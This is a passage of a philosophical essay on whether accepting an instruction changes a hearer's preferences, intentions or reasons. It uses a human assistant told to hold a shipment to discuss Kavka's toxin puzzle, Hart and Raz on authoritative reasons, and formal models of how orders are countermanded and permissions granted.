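Buridan's ass stands between two equally good piles of hay and starves because it has no reason to choose one over the other. People can pick one anyway. Suppose the assistant holding the shipment can send it on Friday with either of two courier firms, which charge the same and are equally reliable. He picks the one on Mill Street and starts planning around it. He now intends to use that firm but doesn't prefer it, and he wouldn't mind if someone told him that the other firm was coming instead.

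Neither preference theory describes the assistant well before he picks a firm. He can't have an effective preference for each firm, because only one can take the boxes and he would have to rank one above the other. Starr represents indifference between two alternatives by ranking each only above the impossible. But Starr also requires that good choices can all come true together, so an indifferent assistant would count as irrational. It would be better to give the assistant two competing preference relations, as Starr does for the child who may choose between chores.

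When the assistant picks Mill Street, he drops one preference relation and keeps the one that ranks using Mill Street above not using it. This gives the right result for what he does next. But on Starr's account, an agent who strictly prefers one alternative to another would always choose it, and the assistant might well pick the other firm next week for no reason. The ranking reflects which firm he picked, not which he thinks better, so in this case the preference theorist is calling an intention a preference.

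The example may not be about intentions. Philosophers commonly think we may choose between equally good actions without a stronger reason for either, but may not believe one proposition rather than another without a stronger reason for it. *The Beliefs and Intentions of Buridan's Ass* (2017) explains this contrast by a difference between rational intentions and rational actions, rather than between practical reasoning and reasoning about what to believe. So perhaps the donkey could rationally eat from the left pile without having to intend to eat from the left rather than the right. This is less convincing for the assistant, who settles on a firm days before collection and has to tell the warehouse which van to expect.

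### A reward for intending

In 1983 the philosopher Gregory Kavka published a puzzle about a billionaire and a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. If you form the intention, you will have the money before it is time to drink, and you are free to change your mind.

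Let *M* be the value of the money and *T* the cost of being ill. The possible results are as follows:

| | You drink | You don't drink |
|---|---|---|
| You intended to drink | *M* − *T* | *M* |
| You didn't intend to drink | −*T* | 0 |

Whatever you intended at midnight, you do better by *T* if you don't drink. Mele explains in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs* that you seem to have a reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink. Because you know this in advance, it's hard to see how you could sincerely decide to drink. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* reports that most philosophers think an ordinary rational person couldn't form the intention just by deciding to, even though drinking is well within her power.

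You would like to have intended to drink, and you would like not to drink, so you rank the top right corner of the table first. These preferences don't conflict, but ranking this outcome highest doesn't enable you to bring it about. So a preference for *having* an intention isn't an intention, however strong the preference is. A careful preference theorist can accept this, since he would identify the intention to drink with a preference for drinking. You have no such preference, so he can also explain why you fail to get the money.

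He has more trouble if David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, the best-known dissenters from the majority view, are right. Suppose you can intend to drink only if you would drink when the time came. You then have to choose between *M* − *T* and 0, and a million dollars is worth a day's illness. Mintoff, citing Gauthier, sets out the principle behind this reasoning in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*. It can be rational to commit yourself to an action that you expect to be worse than some alternative when you perform it, provided you expect your life to go better than if you had made no commitment. On this view, you could rationally drink tomorrow while preferring not to, because of what you intended tonight.

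In *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, Wapner (2024) built a mathematical model to find the best course of action and concluded that the resulting recommendation is irrational. He thinks this failure reveals something about intention. I suspect it also reflects the disagreement over whether to evaluate the whole plan or each action when its time comes.

Alberts reports in *Bratman on Intending* that Bratman rejects both "resolution" and "sophistication" and takes a position between them. Bratman thinks resolution gives people too little freedom to change course when they come to rank their options differently, while sophistication can't explain why we should sometimes keep an intention that goes against our current ranking. His alternative depends on whether we would later regret what we did. Someone who resolved to stop after one glass of wine may regret a second, so she has reason to keep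 her resolution even if she now wants the wine more. In the toxin case, someone who already has the million dollars is unlikely to regret not drinking the toxin, so she lacks this reason to follow through.

Bratman's view allows intentions to differ from current preferences in the wine case but not in the toxin case. The toxin puzzle is therefore weaker evidence against the preference answer than Buridan's ass is, unless one already agrees with Gauthier. It is also an unusual model for instructions, because the billionaire offers a reason to intend to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it, whereas a manager who tells her assistant to hold the shipment normally gives him a reason to hold it.

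### Intentions as desires joined with beliefs

Some philosophers think that intentions are not a separate state that preferences would need to replace. Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, argues that you intend something if you desire it and have a suitably related belief about how to achieve it. Philosophers generally agree that intentions are closely linked to desires and beliefs, as the Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* notes, but they disagree about whether intentions involve anything more.

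If an intention is just a desire combined with a belief about how to satisfy it, accepting an instruction may at first change a belief rather than a plan or a preference. For example, an assistant might already want to stay on good terms with his manager. When she tells him to hold a shipment, he comes to believe that holding it is the way to do that. This belief and the desire he already had together make up his intention to hold the shipment.

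The simplest version of this account gives him too many intentions. He also wants to ship today and knows how to load the van, so he would intend to ship as well. A reductionist can avoid this by saying that only a desire strong enough to prevail makes an intention, or by requiring more of a suitable belief. On the first reply, an intention is a strong preference joined with a belief about means, which brings the account close to Condoravdi and Lauer's effective preferences.

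Bratman answers that even the strongest desire only influences what we do, whereas an intention controls it. An intention also tends to persist without further deliberation, and we use it as a starting point for other plans. An assistant who on balance preferred to hold the shipment, but was still weighing it up, wouldn't rebook the courier until he had settled the question. Donald Davidson had tried to explain acting with an intention in terms of desires and beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he realised in 1978 that you can intend to write a book review before opening the book, so there may be no action for the desire and belief to explain. He then identified an intention with an unconditional judgement in favour of an action. Buridan cases count against this view too, because the assistant doesn't judge Mill Street to be better than the other firm.

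Sinhababu replies that desires and beliefs can explain why forming an intention usually makes us stop deliberating, and also why it sometimes doesn't. He makes similar replies to the objections that we normally know what we are doing when we act intentionally and that we can choose which reasons to act on. Desires and beliefs can certainly explain why we stop deliberating in some cases, since deliberation takes time and someone who already has a clear favourite may not want to continue. Nevertheless, King (2018), in *The Mechanics and Psychology of Practical Reasoning*, a commentary on Sinhababu's later book *Humean Nature*, asks him to say more clearly what he takes intention to be.

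Another reductive strategy appeals only to beliefs. Broome considers whether someone who intends an end but not the necessary means must have inconsistent beliefs. Suppose she always knows what she does and doesn't intend, and believes that whatever she intends will happen. She then believes that she will achieve the end, that she can't achieve it without the means, that she won't take the means unless she intends to, and that she doesn't intend to. These beliefs can't all be true, so we wouldn't need a separate requirement on intentions to explain what is wrong with her.

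Broome rejects the assumption that people always know what they intend, using an example adapted from Bratman. You usually shop on Fridays. In July you learn that the shops will be shut on the last Friday in August, so you form the intention to shop on the Thursday that week. By early August this has slipped your mind, and if anyone asked, you would say you'll shop on Friday as usual. But you still have the intention, and when the week arrives you will remember it, write a list on Wednesday evening and go to the shops on Thursday. In the meantime you could fail to intend something that shopping on Thursday requires, without having inconsistent beliefs.

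A defender of the desire-belief account could explain why you won't shop on Friday by saying that you wanted groceries and believed the shops would be shut that day all along, even while you weren't thinking about either. But suppose Wednesday and Thursday were equally convenient and you just picked Thursday. You didn't want groceries more on one day than on the other, and your belief about Friday didn't favour either. To explain why you wait until Thursday, the account needs something that records which day you picked, which is the role Bratman gives to intentions.

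## Following an instruction one would rather not follow

The assistant who holds the shipment until Friday would rather send it today, so he has a preference to overcome, unlike someone who picks one of two equally convenient days to go shopping. Veltman suggests that many people who receive instructions are in the assistant's position, so a theory of acceptance has to account for them.

Whether agreeing changes the assistant's preferences depends on what "preference" means. The word can mean what he would like or enjoy, how he ranks his options after considering everything that matters to him, or what he is disposed to choose.

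### Liking, choosing and ranking

Suppose shipping the boxes today would clear the warehouse floor and let the assistant go home early. He agrees to wait, but he would still enjoy shipping them today more than waiting. If a preference is a liking, then accepting an instruction does not by itself change the hearer's preferences, though likings sometimes change after someone follows an instruction. A child whose father says "Try an olive" may find that she likes olives, but she finds this out by tasting one, after she has accepted the instruction.

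Economists often define "preference" without reference to what people like. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, describes the theory of revealed preference, on which you prefer *x* to *y* if you choose *x* when you could have had *y*. The theorist then assigns a higher number, called utility, to whatever you prefer. Sen objects that, with these definitions, egoists, altruists and political militants all maximise their own utility, provided their choices are consistent. He traces the approach to the idea that we can learn someone's attitudes only from what they choose.

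By this definition, the assistant prefers holding the shipment if he holds it when he could have sent it. If he would have sent it without the instruction, his preference has changed, whatever he says about his reluctance. The claim that acceptance changes preferences is then true by definition whenever the instruction changes what someone does, but it becomes a claim about compliance rather than acceptance. If he agrees to wait but forgets and sends the shipment, he counts as preferring to send it even though he accepted the instruction.

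A defender could reply that acceptance changes what the assistant would choose if he remembered. But what people would choose also depends on what they believe. In an example from the philosopher Francesco Guala, Vincent eats at Pizza Bella Napoli because he prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio, while Tony eats there because he wrongly believes that Pizza Vesuvio is closed. The philosopher Johanna Thoma, who defends a version of revealed preference, would describe each man's options as he sees them, so that Tony never had a choice between the two restaurants. Similarly, an assistant who leaves the boxes where they are because he thinks the van has broken down hasn't chosen to hold them. To distinguish him from an assistant who is following the instruction, we have to know what each believes, so we can no longer infer their preferences from their behaviour alone, as the theory was meant to let us do.

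Hausman (2005) argues in *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference* that economists should use a single conception of preference and analyse the many factors that determine it. He defines a preference as a total ranking, so to prefer *x* to *y* is to rank *x* higher in light of everything one considers relevant to the choice, which can include enjoyment, duty, fear of the boss and mere whim. Such a ranking needn't be wise or carefully considered. He contrasts total rankings with partial ones, such as a woman's ranking of her options by her own enjoyment or by the benefit to her uncle. Condoravdi and Lauer's effective preferences are similar to total rankings, since an agent has them only after ranking her desires against her obligations.

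If preferences are total rankings, the claim that acceptance changes them is substantive, because it could be false. It is plausible for the reluctant assistant, who ranked shipping first before the manager spoke and ranks holding first afterwards. But suppose he had already noticed that the customer was closed and decided to wait. When the manager tells him to hold the shipment, he accepts, and holding stays at the top of his ranking. His response to other circumstances changes, however. Before the instruction, he would have shipped if the customer had turned out to be open, whereas now he would wait, or at least ask the manager first. A theory that represents acceptance only as a reordering of options would miss this change.

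### Commitment against preference

Sen thinks people sometimes act against their preferences, and he distinguishes two ways concern for others can affect what we do. If knowing that other people are being tortured makes you ill, he calls your concern sympathy. If it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, he calls your concern commitment. Acting from sympathy can serve your own welfare, since stopping the torture would make you feel better. If you act from commitment, you may choose an option that you expect to leave you worse off than another would. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), a commentary on Sen's essay, describes this as choosing an outcome that we don't subjectively prefer.

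The assistant could hold the shipment out of sympathy or commitment. If he holds it because the manager's disappointment would spoil his weekend, he acts from sympathy, and holding may be better for him overall. Now suppose she is away until next week and would never find out, and he wouldn't feel guilty about shipping. If he still holds the boxes because he thinks the decision is hers, and expects to be worse off than if he had shipped, he acts from commitment.

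Sen also defines commitment more broadly, to include people whose choice happens to be the best one for them, as long as they would have made it even if it were not. The assistant who had already decided to wait may fit this definition once he accepts the instruction. He expects to do well by holding, but he would hold even if he didn't expect to.

Hausman replies that commitment conflicts with preference only if we leave commitments out of what people prefer, as everyday speech does. In a total ranking, the assistant's commitment is one of the reasons holding comes first. Hausman agrees that Sen's argument shows choice can diverge from personal welfare, but he denies that preference is the same as welfare. In his example, Abigail can prefer that the Republicans win a majority in the Senate while correctly believing that this won't affect her own interests.

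Hausman has a good case for economics, where a forecaster may not need to know whether the boxes stay put because of duty or affection. But he concedes that his conception is a poor one for understanding how people deliberate, and acceptance is partly a matter of deliberation. Commitment, affection, fear and a change of mind about the customer could all lead the assistant to rank holding first. To find out what accepting the instruction did, we need to know how it affected his reasons.

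### Orders that replace deliberation

*Mandatos y razones jurídicas dotadas de autoridad* (Hart 1997), the Spanish translation of his 1982 essay, starts from Thomas Hobbes's definition of a command as telling someone to do something without expecting them to have any reason for it other than the speaker's will. Hart concludes that a person who gives a command wants the hearer to be guided by it instead of deliberating for himself. She doesn't want him to weigh the command against his other reasons, even as the strongest of them, because he would then still be deciding on the merits. Hart calls the reason she means to give *peremptory*, a term from Roman law for steps in a procedure that cut off further argument.

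Hart also calls such reasons *content-independent*. Ordinarily, a reason for doing something is connected with what one does. A cold room is a reason to close the window because closing it will keep the cold out. But a manager can tell her assistant to hold a shipment, repaint the office or phone Leeds, and she means her instruction to be a reason in each case, though the actions have nothing in common. Hart allows that people may treat someone's word as peremptory only within certain areas, so the assistant might treat the manager's word that way about shipments but not about whom he marries.

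Hart describes what the speaker intends, but the hearer may not respond as she intends. He may do what she says only because he has weighed everything up and fears punishment, or because he was going to do it anyway. On Hart's account, neither hearer has taken the command as a peremptory reason. Two reluctant assistants could therefore hold the same shipment in different states of mind. One thinks shipping would be more convenient but the manager has settled the matter. The other works out that shipping would save him an hour and probably cost him his bonus, so he decides to wait.

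Veltman represents the calculating assistant's choice as two lists, one on which he does what he is told and one on which he doesn't, and attaches a reward or penalty to the result of each. "Close the door or I will kick you" attaches a kick to leaving the door open. The threat makes disobedience less attractive, so a preference ordering is the natural way to model its effect. But Hart regards threats as a fallback for when the hearer doesn't accept the command as peremptory. Unlike the command, a threat is meant to enter the hearer's deliberation and outweigh his reasons to disobey.

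For the assistant who regards the matter as settled, a plan is a better model than a preference ranking. A peremptory reason settles a question, as an intention does, but here the manager has settled it. A ranking with holding at the top could result from the assistant's own deliberation or replace it, and we can't tell which from the ranking alone.

Preferences may still explain why he lets her settle such matters. Hart mentions people who accept a commander's word because they want to please, because they grew up in a tradition of obedience, because they think the commands are good for everyone, or because it would be too dangerous to work out each time whether they could get away with disobeying. An assistant with any of these motives could adopt a general policy of letting the manager decide about shipments, and he wouldn't need to consult the motive again when she tells him to hold this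 one.

### The soldier and the van

Hart credits the philosopher Joseph Raz with showing him how important Hobbes's remark was. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), Raz describes a soldier, Jeremy, whose commanding officer orders him to seize and use a tradesman's van. A friend gives Jeremy strong reasons to disobey. Jeremy admits that his friend may be right about the merits but says this makes no difference, because as a subordinate he isn't the one to decide what is best. He would refuse an order to commit an atrocity, but not an ordinary order like this one.

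Raz says the order gives Jeremy an *exclusionary reason*, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. The tradesman's loss still makes taking the van worse, but Jeremy isn't to act on that reason. The order is also a reason to take the van.

Raz's account fits reluctant people better than Hart's does, because it doesn't require them to stop thinking about the merits. An assistant told to hold a shipment may spend all afternoon telling a colleague why it should have gone out. On a strict reading of Hart, it is doubtful that he has accepted the instruction, because he is still deliberating about the question it was supposed to settle. Raz's account allows him to think what he likes about shipping as long as he doesn't act on it.

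Raz argues that an order excludes only reasons within a certain scope, and that the reasons against committing an atrocity lie outside it. On this view, the fact that Jeremy would disobey if the reasons against the order were serious enough doesn't show that an exclusionary reason is just a very heavy ordinary reason.

A smaller case shows the difference between scope and weight more clearly. Suppose the courier offers the assistant $500 off if the shipment goes today, and the manager has already factored in the delivery cost. On Raz's account, the assistant shouldn't ship to get the discount if the manager's instruction excludes considerations of cost. Now suppose the warehouse roof starts leaking, $20 worth of goods will get wet unless the boxes leave, and the assistant can't reach the manager. He may be justified in shipping if her instruction doesn't exclude reasons of this kind. If he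 simply weighed each sum against the instruction, it would be strange for $20 to outweigh it when $500 couldn't.

Someone who prefers weighing can answer that the instruction has great weight against the discount, which the manager considered, and little against the leak, which she didn't foresee. That is possible, but then an instruction's weight depends on what kind of reason opposes it, not only on how strong that reason is, and the proposal is very close to Raz's.

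Raz's account fits an ordering model if we add a step before the ranking. The assistant sets aside the excluded reasons, such as the discount and his wish to go home early, and then ranks his options by the reasons that remain. The instruction counts in favour of holding, so holding comes first unless a reason the instruction doesn't exclude, such as the leak, outweighs it. Bratman's filter removes options however strong the reasons for them, whereas an exclusionary reason keeps shipping as an option but limits the reasons for which he can choose it.

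The extra step explains how Jeremy can think that it would be better to leave the van and still take it. He has one ranking based on all the merits and another based on the reasons he may act on. A single ranking of his options can reproduce his choice, but it can't show that he disagrees with it. Sen suggests that people can rank their rankings, for example by how moral it would be to act on each. If we borrow that idea, accepting an order could leave both of Jeremy's rankings unchanged but change which one he acts on.

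### Reasons the hearer already had

In *Giving Practical Reasons* (2011), David Enoch describes a grocer who raises the price of milk. The grocer gives you a reason to buy less milk, but only because you already had a reason to save money. Enoch calls this *triggering* a reason. He argues that requests and commands also work by triggering, but involve intentions the grocer needn't have. The speaker intends to give you a reason, and intends you to have it partly because you recognise that intention.

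On this view, the assistant already had a reason to follow the manager's instructions about shipments, perhaps because that is his job. Her telling him to hold the boxes makes holding them an instance of following her instructions. Enoch is concerned with reasons and not with preferences, and a person can have a reason that he ignores. But if the assistant cares about doing his job, we can describe what happens to him in terms of preferences. Here is how he might rank four situations from best (1) to worst (4):

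| | He ships today | He holds the shipment |
|---|---|---|
| The manager hasn't told him to hold it | 1 | 2 |
| The manager has told him to hold it | 4 | 3 |

Before she speaks, he assumes that he is in the top row and expects to ship. Once she tells him to hold the shipment, only the bottom row is possible, and holding is the better of its two situations. The ranking of the four situations stays the same, as do his basic preferences for getting boxes out early and for following her instructions. But a derived preference, one he has because of his other preferences and his beliefs, has changed. He now prefers to hold this shipment because he has learned that she told him to.

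Hausman's account of total rankings leads to the same conclusion. He says the rankings economists assume are independent of context, so the alternatives have to include any circumstances that matter. Someone may prefer bread to cereal at breakfast when there is butter, and cereal to bread when there isn't. We can describe her as having one stable ranking if we treat bread with butter available and bread without it as different alternatives. Similarly, accepting the instruction changes the assistant's preference between holding and shipping, but not his preferences between fully described situations. Whether acceptance changes a total ranking therefore depends on how fully we describe the alternatives.

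Starr's rule for imperatives would then add no preference to the assistant's private ranking, because the assistant only needs to learn that the manager has given the instruction. In Starr's model, learning something only removes possibilities. His rule could still describe the ranking that the assistant and the manager share.

Whether an order gives someone a reason to obey can depend on which basic reason it triggers. Hart imagines a sadistic sergeant who gives a forgetful recruit one order after another, hoping he will slip up and be punished. If the recruit realises this, the orders still give him a reason to obey if his basic reason is to do what the sergeant orders, but not if it is to do what the sergeant wants, since the sergeant wants him to fail. Enoch's account works for either basic reason, but an observer who knew only what the recruit had done under sincere orders couldn't tell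 which one he had.

The table also makes acceptance look more automatic than it often is. An assistant with that ranking has nothing left to decide once he has understood the instruction. This may be right for someone who has worked for the manager for years. But a new assistant may never have considered whether she can tell him what to do with shipments. He might understand her, think about it for a minute and only then agree. It is more natural to say that he decided to follow her instructions, and that his decision was a new commitment, than to say that he had the ranking all along and took a minute to discover it. We could give that second description of almost anyone who makes up their mind.

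By saying "Fine, I'll hold it", the assistant may also give himself a reason that the instruction didn't trigger. Hart thinks that promises, like commands, are meant to give peremptory and content-independent reasons, but a promise gives them to the person who makes it. If the assistant's reply amounts to a promise, he has a reason to hold the shipment even if he later decides that the manager had no right to give the order.

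## How accepted instructions are kept, suspended and cancelled

If the assistant has promised the manager to hold the shipment, she can release him from his promise. Suppose that an hour later she learns that the customer's warehouse has opened after all and tells him, "Send it now." The assistant loads the van without thinking he has two orders to reconcile.

In the formal theories, however, the basic rules leave the assistant with two orders to reconcile. Let *s* be "the assistant ships today". Once he accepts "Hold the shipment until Friday", his plan in Veltman's 2018 model contains the list {s: false}. "Send it now" requires {s: true}, so he ends up with the absurd plan. In Starr's model, the second order adds the reverse of the pair that the first order added, which creates a cycle. The sergeant's contradictory orders about the latrine had the same results, even though the manager has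 only changed her mind.

Starr says that contrary orders sound wrong unless the speaker has changed her mind or her orders, but he gives no rule for what happens when she has. In his model, an imperative can only add a pair, and only facts can remove one. If the assistant learns that the boxes have already gone, he discards the pair for holding them. If he becomes certain that they will stay until Friday, the pair remains but no longer ranks holding them above anything that could still happen. An order can therefore end when it is carried out or becomes impossible to carry out, but the model gives the manager no sentence for withdrawing it.

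### Making room for the new order

Veltman (2007), in *The imperative mood in update semantics*, gives a rule for imperatives that includes the missing step. The hearer first weakens his plan just enough to make room for the new order, and then adds the order:

1. Find the strongest plan that requires no more than the old one and that would still have a consistent list after we added the new action.
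2. Add the new action to every list in that plan.

Step 1 leaves the old plan unchanged if it already has room. Suppose the assistant's plan has a single list with three entries: don't ship today, file some invoices, and rebook the courier for Friday.

| Stage | Ship today | File the invoices | Rebook the courier for Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the countermand | Don't | Do | Do |
| After step 1 | No entry | Do | Do |
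| After step 2 | Do | Do | Do |

The weakening has to be minimal so that instructions like the one about the invoices are kept. Deleting the whole list would also have made room for the countermand, but the manager said nothing about the invoices, so the assistant should still file them. The problem is that the rule also keeps the entry for rebooking the courier. The assistant was going to rebook only because he was holding the shipment, but the rebooking doesn't conflict with the countermand, since a van could still come on Friday with nothing to collect. To drop the rebooking, he needs a record of what each entry was for, such as Roberts's structure of goals that serve other goals.

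The rule also misses some countermands. Suppose the manager says, "Don't use the firm on Mill Street," and later, "Use the firm on Mill Street or the one by the station." Her second instruction naturally reads as lifting the ban. But the assistant can obey both instructions by using the firm by the station, so his plan already has room for the new one, and the rule leaves the ban in place.

By the time of Veltman (2011), *Or else, what?*, the two-step rule was gone, and an order that clashed with the hearer's plan produced the absurd plan. One likely reason is a new puzzle in which one doctor tells you not to drink milk and another tells you to drink milk or apple juice. Veltman asks whether you would trust both and conclude that you should drink apple juice, which is what the 2007 rule recommends. In the later versions, an order is compatible with a plan only if each alternative in the order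 fits some list in the plan, and each list in the plan fits some alternative in the order. Drinking milk doesn't fit a plan to avoid milk, so the doctors' instructions clash.

This test also detects the clash about the courier firms, but it doesn't repair it. We could combine the test with the earlier rule and have the assistant weaken his plan until both firms fit, which would lift the ban on Mill Street. That repair wouldn't suit the doctors' instructions. If one doctor had given both, you could assume milk was allowed again, but with two doctors you should probably go back and ask. Similarly, the head of sales contradicts the manager's order when she tells the assistant to ship, but she may have no power to cancel it. To distinguish a countermand from a conflict, we need to know who gave each order and who can overrule whom, as well as the sentence and the hearer's plan.

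### Putting a new ranking on top of an old one

Preference theories can have a revision rule as well. Van Benthem and Liu's *Dynamic logic of preference upgrade* (2007) represents a ranking by drawing a link from each world to every world that is at least as good. An instruction changes the ranking by deleting links, adding them, or both. In the paper's example, a woman is indifferent between taking a trip and staying at home, so links run in both directions. If she accepts a friend's suggestion, "Let's take a trip!", she deletes the link that makes staying at home at least as good, and now prefers the trip.

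The reluctant assistant needs a bigger change. He starts with a single link, which makes shipping at least as good as holding. If he only deletes it, he can no longer compare the two. If he keeps it and adds a link in the other direction, he becomes indifferent. To end up preferring to hold the shipment, he has to delete the old link and add the new one. Van Benthem and Liu define an operation that does both, although they introduce it for statements about what is normally the case and not for orders:

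1. Every world where the new sentence is true ranks above every world where it is false.
2. Within each of these groups, the worlds keep their old order.

Applying the operation to the manager's instructions gives the following results. An equals sign marks a tie, and "ship only" and "hold only" mean that the assistant doesn't file the invoices.

| Stage | Ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| Before the manager speaks | (ship and file = ship only), (hold and file = hold only) |
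| After "Hold the shipment" | (hold and file = hold only), (ship and file = ship only) |
| After "File the invoices" | hold and file, ship and file, hold only, ship only |
| After "Send it now" | ship and file, ship only, hold and file, hold only |

The countermand doesn't create a cycle, and the instruction about the invoices still applies. The assistant now puts shipping first, but among the worlds where he ships, he still prefers those where he files the invoices.

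Before the countermand, however, shipping the boxes and filing the invoices ranks above holding the boxes without filing the invoices. If the assistant couldn't both hold the boxes and file the invoices, he would have to file the invoices and let the boxes go, just because the manager mentioned the invoices last. Van Benthem and Liu acknowledge that their operation treats the latest suggestion as a command, and they say this is often too strong because some instructions are more urgent than others.

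A more serious problem arises if the manager says only, "Forget what I said about Friday." The assistant should then go back to preferring to ship, but the operation erased that preference when he accepted the order to hold, and it can't be recovered from the new ranking. We could put shipping on top, but that is the effect of "Send it now", and the manager hasn't told him to send anything.

A preference theorist can solve this by keeping the sources of the ranking separate from the ranking itself. In one version of the logic in van Benthem and Liu's *Deontic Logic and Changing Preferences*, preferences come from explicit criteria arranged in a "priority graph". The manager's order could be one criterion, and the assistant's wish to clear the warehouse floor could be another with lower priority. To cancel the order, we would delete the manager's criterion and recompute the ranking, which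 the assistant's own wish would then decide. This gives the right result, but only because the criteria work much like a To-Do List.

Alternatively, the order may never have changed the assistant's preferences. Yamada (2008), in *Logical dynamics of some speech acts that affect obligations and preferences*, extends van Benthem and Liu's logic of preferences with a separate update for obligations. On his view, a command changes someone's obligations by convention, and any change in their preferences is a further effect. If so, the manager can end the assistant's obligation just by saying so, and she doesn't need to restore his wish to ship because he never lost it.

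### Which acts a permission releases

"You can send it today if you like" cancels the order to hold without replacing it. Sentences like this raise a problem that David Lewis posed in the 1970s. He imagines a game in which a master gives a slave orders and permissions, which change which possible worlds are permissible. The effect of an order is clear, since the worlds where the slave disobeys it stop being permissible. A permission has to make some forbidden worlds permissible again, but it isn't clear which ones. Suppose the slave has orders to work every day and the master gives him Friday off. He still has to work on Saturday, so the permission can't allow every world where he rests on Friday, because in some of them he rests on Saturday too.

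The same problem arises for the assistant. If permission to ship made every world where he ships permissible, that would include worlds where he also throws the invoices away. If it made only one such world permissible, he might be allowed to ship only in the blue van at seven minutes past three. We want it to make permissible the worlds where he ships and otherwise follows his orders, but we can't tell from a set of permissible worlds what "otherwise" covers, because the set doesn't preserve the separate orders that produced it.

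Veltman has an answer, because to-do lists do keep orders separate. His rule for permissions weakens the plan only enough to allow the permitted act. In his example, a visitor isn't supposed to take a beer from his fridge without asking. If he says she may have one, he lifts that prohibition and leaves the others in place. Similarly, permission to ship removes "don't ship today" from the assistant's list but not the entry about the invoices.

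The rule also handles either-or permissions. Suppose a guest's plan is the list {apple: false, pear: false}, and the host says, "You may take an apple or a pear." The plan now has to allow each alternative. Veltman replaces the list with two, {pear: false} and {apple: false}, which is a smaller change than removing both entries. The guest can take an apple if she leaves the pears, or a pear if she leaves the apples, so she may take either fruit but not both.

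Lewis's problem returns if we apply Veltman's 2018 definition of weakening literally, because it allows a weaker plan to contain new lists. We could keep the guest's original list and add two more, one describing a very specific way of taking an apple without a pear, and the other a very specific way of taking a pear without an apple. By his definition, this plan is stronger than the one in his example, so his rule shouldn't choose the plan he gives. His examples make sense if weakening can only remove entries or split lists. Even then, the result depends on how we divide up the original orders. If a single entry is "keep the boxes here and dry", removing it to let the assistant ship the boxes also lets him leave them out in the rain.

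A colleague who knows what the manager has decided can say "You may ship today" to inform the assistant of a permission rather than grant it, and she can be wrong. Veltman therefore has a separate rule for reports, which checks whether the plan already allows the act, without removing any prohibitions.

### Exceptions, standing orders and lapsed purposes

Veltman quotes the philosopher and linguist Hans Kamp, who wrote in 1973 that a permission removes prohibitions from a list either for a short while or for good. The visitor who may have a beer tonight should presumably ask again next week. Veltman's lists don't contain dates, so they can't represent a prohibition that comes back.

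The difference between suspending and cancelling an instruction matters most for standing orders. "Hold the shipment until Friday" expires on Friday, but an assistant told "Always hold shipments when the customer is shut" must still follow the order after obeying it a hundred times. If his manager then says "Send it now" about one shipment, she has probably made an exception, and he should still hold the next shipment if the customer is shut. Deleting the standing order would remove his instruction to do so. It is better to represent the order as a conditional goal, as Roberts does, and add the exception to its condition.

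Sometimes an order seems to have ended but hasn't. Suppose a colleague tells the assistant that the boxes have gone, and the assistant later finds them under a tarpaulin. He should surely go on holding them. But in Starr's model, he discarded the pair for holding when he accepted his colleague's remark, and correcting the mistake doesn't bring it back. Van Benthem and Liu offer an alternative, which they use to model regret. New information changes which worlds an agent thinks she might be in, but the model keeps the other worlds and their ranking. She can know that a trip is off and still rank it above staying at home. They contrast such "nostalgic" people with realists, who adjust their preferences to the facts. Keeping the old ranking helps with instructions, because the assistant could use it again once he found the boxes.

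An order can also lose its purpose before anyone cancels it. Suppose the customer, not the manager, phones at noon to say that his warehouse is open. The manager's reason for holding the shipment, that nobody could receive it, is gone. On Roberts's account, the order no longer applies if holding the boxes no longer fits the assistant's goals better than sending them. However, Hart holds that someone who accepts an order as an order lets it replace his own judgement about the merits.

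The obvious step is to call the manager. If he can't reach her, he has to judge whether the closed warehouse was her only reason, and he could be wrong, because she might also have been waiting for the customer to pay. When she cancels the order herself, he doesn't have to work out her reasons.

### When to reopen the question

The assistant also has his own intention to consider. As Mintoff summarizes Bratman's account, relevant new information can lead us to reopen a question that an intention had settled. Bratman adds that we seldom deliberate about whether to deliberate, so he mostly evaluates our habits of reconsidering rather than each occasion. A good habit serves us well in the long run, though it will sometimes make us stick to a plan we would have done better to drop.

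In *On the Normativity of Intentions*, Verbeek describes someone who decides to phone a colleague the next day and then doesn't. He may have had a good reason to reconsider, such as learning something new or realising that the call had always been a bad idea. But if he keeps going over the same considerations until he no longer feels like calling, we can criticise him for being fickle.

Richard Holton gives a stricter account of resolutions, which are intentions we form partly to withstand inclinations we expect to have later. He thinks it is reasonable not to reconsider a resolution when the inclinations it was meant to overcome arise, but reasonable to reconsider it if circumstances change in a way that defeats its purpose. The assistant knew when he agreed to wait that he would want to clear the floor and go home early, so having that wish at four o'clock is no reason to reconsider. The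 customer's phone call is a reason to reconsider, although he may decide only to ask the manager.

Most philosophers would say that, if nothing new has happened, his intention to hold the shipment is not itself a reason to hold it. They rely on what Broome, following Bratman, calls the bootstrapping objection, which is that if you have no reason for or against doing something, deciding to do it can't make it something you ought to do. The objection is even clearer for wicked intentions. In Verbeek's example, planning to poison a rich uncle for the inheritance doesn't give someone a reason to poison him.

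Verbeek nevertheless argues that we often do create reasons by forming intentions. He rejects the view that intentions merely report reasons we already had, and the view that a person who fails to carry one out violates only a requirement of rationality. One point in his favor is that intentions seem to affect what we should do. Some of that effect can be indirect, and Mintoff lists three possibilities that Bratman discusses without endorsing. You may want to be someone who sticks to decisions, you may take your intention as evidence that you will act and so plan around it, or you may take it as evidence that you had good reasons.

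Once the manager has countermanded the order by saying, "Forget what I said about Friday," it would be odd for the assistant to go on holding the boxes because he has intended to for the past hour. Verbeek could reply that the intention gives him a reason only as long as it lasts, but that doesn't explain why the intention should end when the order does. If the assistant has told the customer to expect the boxes on Friday, however, he has a reason to wait that the countermand doesn't remove.

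### The robot and the beer

Computer scientists who wanted to build agents with intentions had to specify when an agent should give one up. Many used a design based on Bratman's work, in which the program keeps separate records of the agent's beliefs, its desires and the intentions it has settled on.

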